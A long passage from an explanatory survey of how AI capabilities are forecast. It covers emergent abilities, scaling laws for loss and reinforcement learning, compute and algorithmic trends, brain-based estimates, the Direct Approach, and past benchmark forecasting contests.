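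Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the sudden jumps usually come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to get all five tokens of an answer right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises evenly from 30% to 50%, 70% and 90%, the score rises from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%. On a test with 100 questions, a model with a 0.2% chance of getting each one right would usually score zero, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

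When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for each correct token, the GPT-3 arithmetic scores rose smoothly. With more test questions, they also found that the small models did better than chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, occurred under two scoring rules. One requires the exact answer, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. They also created sudden jumps in the scores of image-recognition models by choosing a strict enough rule.

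This explains many of the jumps, but a forecaster still has to predict when they will happen. An accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit, so the strict score is often the one that matters. A forecaster who can predict p can calculate the strict score from it, though only roughly, because real tokens are not independent. It is therefore better to extrapolate p, which changes smoothly, and then convert it to the strict score.

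Other evidence suggests that some thresholds are real. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of different sizes on the same mixture of text. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On several tasks, including MMLU, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell below a certain value, even with smoother scoring rules.

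A further problem with multiple-choice tests is that the loss depends only on the probability of the right token, while the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right option 20% and a tempting wrong option 25%, and a larger model gives them 40% and 45%. The larger model has a much lower loss on the right answer but still picks the wrong one. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change.

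Some predictions of scores have nevertheless been accurate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta predicted its largest model's score on a science exam in two steps. Meta first used compute to predict how much probability the model would give to the right answers, then used the results of other models to convert that probability into a score. The prediction covered about four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low.

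In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied about 100 public models instead of training their own. They found that three underlying factors account for about 97% of the variation in the models' benchmark scores. Within each family of models, these factors rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, though families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. With this many models, they had enough data to fit S-shaped curves to several supposedly emergent abilities and to predict the stronger models' scores from the weaker ones'. They could also predict how well GPT-4 carries out multi-step tasks as an agent from its scores on simpler tests. Predicting agent performance this way requires those scores, so it is of little use for a model that nobody has trained yet.

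Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) give a less favorable picture in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They examined data on 46 tasks and found that for 18 of them (39%), the score improved predictably as the loss fell. On the other tasks, the score got worse, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy to show a trend. Seemingly harmless choices, such as which text the researchers used to measure the loss, could change which of two training sets looked better.

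The models in that data had at most 7 billion parameters, and many of the tasks were probably too hard for them, so the 39% may be too pessimistic for larger models. Gadre and colleagues (2024) produced the data for *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. But they accurately predicted an average score from runs with a twentieth of the compute. They averaged over 17 tasks on which small models already did clearly better than chance. As with GPT-4's programming problems, the researchers had selected these tasks for being predictable.

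It is uncertain how far ahead researchers can predict a real jump in capability. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on the task itself, which makes the ability appear in weaker models. They could then sometimes predict the jump in models trained with up to four times as much compute. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss across a much larger difference in compute, a factor of 10,000.

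### Reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use

The formulas above cover pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. They can also use more compute each time the model runs, for example by letting it reason at length before it answers. The formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β doesn't include either of these ways to improve the model's abilities.

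*Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the reasoning model o1, graphs the model's accuracy on a difficult mathematics contest for high school students against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute used to answer questions. In each graph, accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of compute, over about two orders of magnitude. Using a hundred times more compute to answer questions raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%. The line for reinforcement learning was only about half as steep, so the same gain would take roughly 10,000 times the compute. Both lines are probably the middle sections of S-curves.

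Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted such S-curves in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 processor hours. They fitted each curve to the early part of a training run and used it to predict the rest, in one case up to 100,000 processor hours. Some changes to the method raised the ceiling of the curve, while others only helped the model reach the same ceiling sooner. A method that looks better in a short run can therefore do worse in a long one. The predictions were good, but they covered only new problems of the same kind as the training problems, so they do not show how much the model would improve at anything else.

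The simplest way to use more compute when running a model is to let it try many times. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open model 250 attempts at each problem in a set of real software problems. The share it solved at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Repeated attempts help only if something, such as a program that tests the code, can identify a correct one.

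More attempts or longer reasoning can also replace some pretraining. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that a small model given extra compute when answering could beat a model 14 times larger on problems where the small model already had some success. On the hardest problems, pretraining a larger model worked better. A forecast that counts only training compute will therefore be too low for a model that reasons for a long time, by an amount that depends on the task.

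### Whether loss measures capability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies treat loss as a general measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large amount of text, and that other methods mostly make use of that intelligence. Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, because the better a model predicts a token, the less space the token takes to store. Pachocki wanted AI companies to compare their losses and base shared safety limits partly on them.

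With the proposal, OpenAI reported a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, so small differences on this scale evidently matter a great deal. If these are natural logarithms per token, as in Raschka's explanation, the typical probability that the models gave the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%, and it would be 50% at 0.69.

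*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all measured on the same held-out code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. A drop from 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken more than six years at the earlier rate but takes less than eleven months at the later one. Anyone who extrapolated the earlier trend would have expected far too little improvement, whether they used a linear or a logarithmic scale, because the two are almost the same over such a narrow range.

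It is unclear whether a scaling argument would have done better. OpenAI's graph has dates on its horizontal axis, and Raschka would like to see one with training compute instead. Without that graph, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the acceleration came from larger runs and how much from better methods. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, now at Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Outside estimates had been much higher. A forecaster who combined those estimates with a scaling law from 2022 would have been wrong about both the compute and its relation to loss, and the two errors could have partly cancelled out only by luck.

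Part of the acceleration could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a worry that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artifact, because the test consists of code and recent models train on more of it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

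Even with perfect measurements, forecasters still have to say which abilities go with which loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody on Earth predicted this. OpenAI learned that a loss of 0.76 was enough for new mathematics only when a model reached it. OpenAI also expects "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, which is a real prediction but too vague to score properly.

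Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered for Anthropic on December 4. This is the same Jared Kaplan whose team published the 2020 scaling laws. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to it as a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning. The evidence comes largely from OpenAI's own models. Faisal gives the losses next to the scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks in the way that Ho and colleagues proposed:

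| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at practically the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, yet o1 and o3 both score higher. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. In Kaplan's view, a low loss indicates a minimum level of capability, but a model with a higher loss is not necessarily weak.

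Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's graph. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and have similar losses, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. Someone who tracked only the loss would have thought AI made no progress in those years.

Loss is also easy to manipulate. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan thinks a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, without weakening the model. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could be as capable as any other. Such manipulation matters less for forecasting than for regulation, since a company has no reason to distort a number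 it uses only for its own planning.

Ivanov also estimated how much capability improves without a fall in loss. The study used 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each underlying base model's loss on recent text and fitted a formula that predicts the capability score from the loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that yearly gain would have occurred without any improvement in loss. The uncertainty range is 35% to 75%.

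Ivanov got similar results when measuring the loss on code, web pages and other text. This weakens Ord's suspicion somewhat, although none of the 19 models came from OpenAI's closed series. The 52% also comes from a period when companies were free to improve pretraining. If a limit or a shortage of compute stopped them, they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and that share could rise.

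## Arguments from compute trends and the brain

To turn a scaling law into a forecast with dates, people usually argue in four steps:

1. Developers multiply the compute of their largest training runs by a steady factor each year.
2. Better algorithms and data reduce the compute that a given level of capability requires, also by a steady factor each year.
3. The product of the two factors is the yearly growth of effective compute.
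4. Capability rises with effective compute, so a forecaster can extend both trends and work out how capable future models will be.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) has training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute grows more than tenfold a year. The research institute Epoch AI has a slightly higher figure for training compute. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows fivefold annual growth for leading language models since 2020. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises about 1.5-fold, and multiplying the two gives roughly the same figure.

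At this rate, training compute grows by a factor of 5⁵ = 3,125 in five years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly projects about 3,000 times today's compute by 2030 if the trend continues. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is the one for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Five more years of growth would bring that to about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Estimates of the second factor vary much more. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a gain of about 1.6 times a year when the data and the model's size stay the same. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets about 3 from the falling price of running models, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Ho and colleagues, who built the capability index, get about 6. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led that work, guesses 10, with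 an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. With fivefold growth in training compute, these estimates give:

| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 8× | 33,000× |
| 3× | 15× | 760,000× |
| 6× | 30× | 24 million× |
| 10× | 50× | 310 million× |

The table leaves out the highest estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year, from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective compute grew about 800,000-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, not counting improvements made after pretraining. The second row is therefore another increase of that size.

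Ho and colleagues also provide numbers for the fourth step. For models built in the same way, they assume that capability is

C = k ln F + b,

where F is training compute and b rises as algorithms improve. From three families of Llama models they estimate that k is 0.168, and they find that b rises by 0.297 a year. Fivefold growth in compute adds 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 units a year, so compute and algorithms together add about 2.8 units in five years. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, which makes the five-year forecast a little under three such steps.

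This forecast is less uncertain than the table suggests. Ho and colleagues calculate b by subtracting the effect of compute from the capability that models reached. If they have overestimated k, algorithms contributed more than they estimate, but the total stays the same. Their range for the algorithmic gain, from 1 to 50 times a year, therefore has little effect on the forecast as long as both trends continue. If compute stops growing, however, they would expect anything from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

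### Whether the two factors are independent

Multiplying the factors makes sense only if better algorithms help equally at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed many of the period's innovations from a small model and found that these innovations together accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

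The big gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. To reach one level of loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a lower level, 29 times as much. By the paper's extrapolation, this change and the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and the amount of training text explain 88% of the gain it could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

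If they are right, much of the apparent steady progress from new ideas comes from two old ideas whose benefit grows as developers add compute. A slowdown in compute would then reduce both factors, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues. Anson Ho finds this plausible but notes that the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions concern models at 10²³. Ho adds that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

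That observation is also a problem for the first step. Epoch AI has little data on the training compute of closed models since early 2025, and Sam McCandlish's disclosure puts most of the 2026 Claude models below a fifth of Grok 4's compute. The fivefold trend describes 2020 to 2025 well, but it may already have weakened at some leading companies.

### Limits on compute

Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, the stock would grow 243-fold in five years. If training runs grew 3,125-fold over the same period, they would have to use a share of the world's compute about 13 times as large, or last longer.

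Developers have increased training compute by using more chips and by running them for longer. Training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year, according to Epoch AI. It expects them to reach about nine months around 2027 and sees little economic sense in going further. If runs stopped lengthening, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and the increase over five years would be about 580-fold instead of 3,125-fold. Companies could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

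Their share of the chips can't grow for long either. Anthropic and OpenAI probably had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, You calculates, quadrupling would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. You thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth, but doesn't expect progress to stop, because constant spending would still add chips for years and the chips would keep improving.

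Money is the more immediate worry. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the capital spending of five large technology companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) replies that AI companies can borrow. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for data centers and chips that Anthropic will use, under a plan Anthropic announced when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion. The chipmaker Broadcom promised to cover losses on most of the chip loans. Investors charged 5.75% interest on the largest part of that protected debt and 8.5% on the unprotected part. Borrowing answers the objection for the next year or two, but it is a weaker answer over five years, because Broadcom and Google, which backs the data center loans, both profit from the same boom and could become less willing to guarantee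 loans if it ended.

AI already draws tens of gigawatts of power worldwide, about as much as New York State. A data center that uses a gigawatt takes about two years to build, so a company has to decide to build one well before it needs the power. Builders have kept up so far. Since August 2024, the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI.

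The supply of text is harder to expand. Longterm Wiki, summarizing Epoch AI's research, puts the stock of high-quality text at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. By the 2022 scaling formula, training optimally with 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP would require about 4,700 trillion tokens, or 16 times that stock. Repeating the text four times would supply only about a quarter of the tokens needed. Developers would have to generate text with other models or use much of the compute for reinforcement learning, and the formula doesn't predict the results of either.

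Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* finds that developers can probably overcome each of the bottlenecks it examined. But the trend will continue only if they overcome all of them, and people tend to overestimate the chance of that, as Tversky and Kahneman found for plans with many necessary steps.

### Diminishing returns

Toby Ord thinks people misread the scaling laws even when the compute is available. *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay published by the research group Forethought, notes that under the 2020 law, loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the twentieth root of compute, so halving it takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In most fields, Ord writes, people would take such rapidly growing requirements as a sign that an approach was failing. Ord also argues that better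 algorithms reduce the compute needed for each step but don't change how fast that requirement grows. The LSTM experiments are evidence against this last claim, because the transformer's advantage grew with scale.

Ord also explains why AI companies were right to be impressed. Their initial budgets were so small that they could afford to multiply them by thousands, and a modest gain in quality might be worth far more than it cost. So progress can be fast from year to year even if each dollar buys little of it. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a forum post, gives the example of a $100,000 query that solves a research problem a $100 query can't, though its author is unsure whether such thresholds are real.

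An older projection by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, shows how a forecast based only on compute budgets can go wrong. It estimated that a $100 million model would pass about 75% of a set of programming tests, a billion-dollar model about 80%, and a trillion-dollar model only 90%. By the time CSET published these figures, people had already beaten them by using existing models more cleverly. The forecast was therefore too low, although the diminishing returns to compute may have been real.

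Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) extends the objection to reinforcement learning. Ord argues that this training helps mostly by teaching models to reason for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them, and expects compute to drive less progress from now on. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that these costs do not last. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, a newer model needed about 5 million, for a third of the cost. The reply estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year, and in September 2026 Epoch AI put the fall at 13-fold. High costs can therefore delay widespread use by a year or two, but they have less effect on when a company with a large budget first demonstrates an ability.

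### Reasoning from the brain

All of these arguments need some measured performance to start from. For abilities that AI doesn't have yet, Erdil proposes starting from the human brain. Erdil's examples of failed anchoring include Frey and Osborne's paper, Ng's table, and the view of AI systems as "prediction machines", which was popular among economists in the late 2010s. The leading systems of the time were good at prediction, so these economists expected future AI to make prediction cheap. Developers then built systems that write and draw. Erdil thinks people are repeating the mistake when they now picture future AI as better and cheaper "generative AI", as the economist Daron Acemoglu does in his estimate of AI's economic effect.

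Erdil chose these forecasts in hindsight, and all of them underestimated AI progress. They show that the error is common among prominent writers, but not how often people who avoid it make better forecasts.

The alternative starts from the fact that brains exist. For any cognitive task that people can do, Erdil argues, the following would be enough for a neural network to do it too:

- 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to run the network, roughly what the brain is thought to perform
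- 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, because a person lives for about a billion seconds by the age of 30
- as much data as a person takes in while learning
- a training algorithm as good as the brain's, which must be smaller than 100 megabytes to fit in the genome, and which an evolutionary search could find with much less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP

The last figure comes from physical limits on how much useful computation could have occurred during evolution. Developers already have the first three for most tasks but lack the algorithm. Their training runs passed 10²⁴ FLOP only about two years before Erdil wrote.

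Erdil assumes that the compute needed to find it is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between what developers have spent so far and 10⁴⁵. If they have spent 10^s FLOP and will increase that total by a factor of 10^g, the probability that they find the algorithm is

P = g / (45 − s).

Erdil expects a thousandfold increase by the end of the decade, so g is 3. Past compute use was probably between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP. With 10³⁰ the probability is 3/15, or 20%, and with 10²⁶ it is 3/19, or about 16%. Erdil uses 20%, then halves it in case the model is wrong, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. The final estimate is "significantly higher" than 10%, because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more training compute.

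The starting point hardly matters, then, even though it is uncertain by a factor of 10,000. The upper limit matters more, since the probability would rise from 20% to 30% if evolution's search needed only 10⁴⁰ FLOP. The shape of the distribution matters most. Spreading it evenly on a linear scale instead of a logarithmic one would reduce the probability to about one in a trillion.

A logarithmic scale is the natural choice for someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude, which is essentially Erdil's justification for using one. It reflects ignorance, though, and no measurement supports giving the range from 10³⁰ to 10³³ the same weight as the range from 10⁴² to 10⁴⁵. The low end arguably deserves more weight, because human researchers, unlike evolution, understand what they are looking for, and until recently they lacked the compute to recognize a good algorithm if they had found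 one. But the calculation assumes the search only takes enough compute, while developers may need ideas that more compute doesn't provide. The 20% estimate is best read as an argument that the probability isn't tiny.

Erdil's reasoning also implies that AI should match people at science sooner than at movement and perception, because evolution had a very long time to refine those abilities but little time to refine scientific reasoning. Economists who studied language models had instead expected jobs requiring scientific skills to resist automation. Recent evidence favors Erdil. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited it with a substantial part of the research.

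### Kurzweil's calculation and the objection to biology

Erdil's best-known predecessor is Kurzweil, who in 1999 estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations per second. He combined this estimate with Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, to predict human-level AI in 2029. In Erdil's terms, the calculation covers only the first condition, the compute to run a brain, and leaves out training and finding the algorithm.

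Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's compute is ten times Erdil's. Chip performance per dollar now improves by 49% a year, so a tenfold difference moves the forecast date by about six years. Calculations of this kind can therefore give a usable date from a very rough estimate of the brain's compute, and the uncertainty in that estimate is a smaller problem than the missing conditions.

Critics object that measurements of the brain are a poor guide to machines. CeSIA describes this objection to the Biological Anchors report, which compared training compute with several biological quantities. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a breakthrough could produce powerful AI with an amount of compute unrelated to any of them. He also noted that the report's central date fits "Platt's law", which holds that forecasters always seem to put human-level AI about 30 years away. Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of 2029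 fits it too. If this pattern is real, forecasters may be choosing assumptions that produce a date they already find reasonable, which would be a form of anchoring.

Defenders reply that such estimates are meant as a soft upper bound. A machine might need far less compute than a brain, but the brain shows that its own amount is enough. This argument supports a bound on the compute needed but not on the date, since a company with enough compute and the wrong algorithm could wait a long time. Erdil's fourth condition is meant to address this problem, and it is the least certain part of the calculation.

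### From loss to human-level text

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) bases its forecast on a scaling law instead of on the brain. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the method. Its main assumption is that if a model's scientific papers are indistinguishable from a scientist's, the model is as good at science as the scientist. A judge reads a text and decides whether a person or the model wrote it. The better the model, the more text the judge needs to be 90% sure.

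The reducible loss, L − E, determines how much text that is. When an ideal judge reads human text, each token raises the log-odds that the model didn't write it by L − E on average. Being 90% sure requires log-odds of ln 9, about 2.2, so the judge needs roughly 2.2 / (L − E) tokens. For Chinchilla, whose reducible loss is 0.247, that is about nine tokens. Human judges need more text, so Epoch multiplies the result by a "slowdown factor", which it left as an adjustable guess.

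Suppose a scientific paper has 5,000 tokens and people need ten times as much text as an ideal judge. The model then has to fool the ideal judge for 500 tokens, which requires a reducible loss of 0.0044. Reaching that loss takes about 10³⁵ FLOP by the original 2022 formula, but only about 10³² by the corrected fit of Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues. The five-year example above, with a threefold algorithmic gain each year, reaches an effective compute of about 4 × 10³² FLOP. That is enough under the corrected fit but far too little under the original formula, so a small correction to the exponents can move the forecast by years.

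With Epoch's own inputs, the method gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100. "Transformative" here means a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Epoch regards the compute requirement as an upper bound, because AI could transform science without imitating scientists perfectly. Reinforcement learning has improved capabilities while loss stayed nearly constant, which supports that view.

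The forecast also depends heavily on spending. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put expectations from a 2022 tournament into the model. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts) and 89 experts. Epoch had assumed that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters expected 6% to 11%. The superforecasters' figures for spending and algorithms moved the median date from 2036 to 2065. Actual training costs have grown 3.5-fold, or 250%, a year, so even Epoch's range was much too low.

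Some teams of superforecasters and experts explained their reasoning. One described anchoring directly, writing that its lower estimates "anchor on present project costs with a modest multiplier". Another made its mistake while reasoning from a scaling law. Citing DeepMind's Chinchilla results, it expected a shortage of text to hold back compute and thought GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. GPT-4 used about 36 times as much compute as Chinchilla.

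Spending explains only part of the disagreement. The model gives a 76% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with Epoch's inputs and 53% with the superforecasters' inputs. When the organizers asked the superforecasters directly, using a definition based on economic growth, their median answer was 3.75%. Most of the gap therefore comes from doubts about the model or about what its threshold would mean for the economy.

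## Forecasting contests scored on benchmark results

The superforecasters who expected slow growth in AI spending also forecast benchmark scores, and several of those questions now have answers. The few such contests with fixed deadlines are the most direct evidence on whether people underestimate AI progress. Jacob Steinhardt started a contest on four benchmarks in 2021, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament followed in 2022, and the website AI Digest surveyed people at the end of 2024 about the year ahead. Language models improved much faster than most participants in the first two contests expected. The forecasts for 2025 were far more accurate, and one was too high.

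### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Steinhardt, whose forecasting course includes the Covid example, posted questions on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on four benchmarks by the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH consists of mathematics contest problems without multiple-choice options, and the best system at the time solved 6.9% of them. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects. Something Something v2 tests video recognition, and adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether a system can recognize images that someone has altered to fool it.

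| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters gave full probability distributions, and the results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside their 90% intervals. Steinhardt wrote in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the true scores lay in the far right tail. However, the forecasters overestimated how much robustness to altered images would improve.

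The MATH forecast looks like anchoring, since the forecasters expected the score to rise about 6 points in the first year and it rose 43. But they did not extrapolate linearly, since they predicted 21%, 31% and 52% for the later years, each 1.5 to 1.8 times the previous forecast. Repeating the gain they predicted for the first year would have given only 30% in 2025. Steinhardt found even the 52% forecast startling at the time, because a system that solved half of these problems would have done better than most people. The record reached 50.3% three years earlier than the forecasters expected.

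That record came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text, which Google published on June 30, 2022, the day the questions closed. By Steinhardt's account, Minerva raised the best score from 7% to 50%. If Google had waited a day, the 12.7% forecast for 2022 would have been slightly too high, but the forecast for 2023 would still have been far too low. The timing therefore affects the 2022 score more than the overall verdict.

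Hypermind's software may have made the forecasts look worse than they were. It limited how wide a distribution could be, which forced some participants to express more certainty than they felt. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that removing the limit would have brought the MMLU result inside the 90% interval. Removing it would probably not have helped with MATH. Lifland hadn't used the maximum width there, and was 90% sure that a score of 50.3% would still have been above the 95th percentile of an unrestricted forecast.

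The prizes were also small. Steinhardt offered $5,000 per benchmark for all four years, or about $20 per question for each of the 60 to 70 participants. To check whether higher pay would improve forecasts, he had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI. Its members used software that did not limit the width of their forecasts. The MATH score reached by June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

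Steinhardt suspected from hallway conversations that machine learning researchers would have done even worse. One had called MATH pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Sarma and colleagues write that researchers had improved their calibration by the contest's second year, but nobody had collected proper forecasts from them in the first year. Researchers did fairly well when they later had to give numbers and could win a little money, so some of the apparent improvement may only be the difference between a casual remark and a considered forecast.

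### A forecast built from parts

In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023 and explained the reasoning behind them. The results on MATH and MMLU were both close to the middle of Steinhardt's distributions. The MATH result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile, and the MMLU result was 86.4%, at the 66th.

For MATH, Steinhardt looked at past trends and also listed the ways in which someone might beat Minerva, with a guess at how many percentage points each would add. The new record came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. A year later Steinhardt estimated what had contributed to it:

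| Source of improvement | Steinhardt's estimate in July 2022 | Contribution as estimated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A better way than majority vote to choose among a model's answers | 8 points, up to 25 | 0 |
| Further training on more mathematical text | about 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, up to 10 | 8 |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 4, but unlikely to happen | 4 |
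| A larger model | about 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More text in pretraining | not considered | 2 |

OpenAI did find a better way to choose among answers, which added about 10 points, but it used training data that the contest's rules did not allow. It also used far less mathematical text than Google had, 1.5 billion tokens compared with 26 billion, which explains the negative entry. Steinhardt had not considered that a new model might be worse than its predecessor in some respect.

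Steinhardt had thought a 14-point gain was easy to imagine, assuming only some of the improvements would happen, and most of them did. Adding 14 points to Minerva's score gives about 64%, but Steinhardt's median was slightly above 69.6%, so the trends must have raised the forecast. A list of known improvements tends to be too short because it leaves out methods nobody has thought of yet. Extrapolating the trend makes some allowance for them.

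The close match between the table's two columns is weak evidence that the method works, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or training data and Steinhardt estimated the contributions after learning the total. The MMLU forecast is easier to judge. Steinhardt expected the gains to come from general improvements in language models rather than work aimed at the exam, and GPT-4 set the record with five example questions in its prompt and no special training. He also expected help from better step-by-step prompting, which OpenAI did not use for that score.

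Steinhardt then ranked everyone who had forecast the two benchmarks:

1. the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, narrowly ahead of Steinhardt
2. the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament
3. the superforecasters in that tournament
4. the forecasters on Hypermind

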